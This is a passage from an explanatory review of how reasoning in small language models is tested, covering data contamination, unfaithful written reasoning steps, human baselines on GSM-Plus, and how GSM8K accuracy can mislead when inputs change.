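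Srivastava and colleagues conclude that small models reason in a structured way and don't just retrieve answers from their training data. They argue that GSM-Plus and the two tests of reasoning steps appeared too late for many of the models to have seen them. This argument is weaker for GSM-Plus, because its problems are variations of GSM8K problems that had been public since 2021. The sorting results don't have this problem, since the lists were random, but a model can sort a list by following a procedure, without understanding a text.

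### When the answer is enough

There is good reason not to put too much weight on these tests, because a model's written steps may not describe how it reached its answer, as the faithfulness tests on e-SNLI showed. In Advani's percentage example, the written step gives 16 but the model answered 12, so the answer must have come from something else, possibly a sound calculation it didn't write down. A bad explanation is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning, and a model may also write a good explanation after reaching its answer some other way.

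A model can also solve problems without writing out its steps. Some of the small student models in the distillation experiments tracked swapped objects almost perfectly when they gave only the answer. There would be no steps to grade for these models, but testing them on changed problems would still work.

People also use shortcuts and make slips. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a person who can solve a problem may still fail when the numbers change. Pupils often calculate without picturing the situation, yet few would say that these pupils can't reason at all. A fair comparison would give people the same tests. Li, Cui and colleagues did this for GSM-Plus, and people scored 96.8% on the original problems and 98.8% on the variations. Those changes, at least, did not make the problems harder for people.

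For many uses, only the answer matters. If a company wants a small model to sort customer messages, and the test messages are a fair sample of those the model will receive, its accuracy on the test predicts how often it will be right, whatever method it uses. The method matters when the inputs change or when somebody relies on the explanation.

Hosseini and colleagues found that accuracy can mislead when the inputs change. They fine-tuned Gemma2 27B on GSM8K solutions and tested it during training. Its score on chained problems, which combine two GSM8K-style problems, rose for the first 100 steps and then fell, while its GSM8K score kept improving until step 400. A developer who looked only at GSM8K would have chosen the later version, even though it was worse at chained problems.
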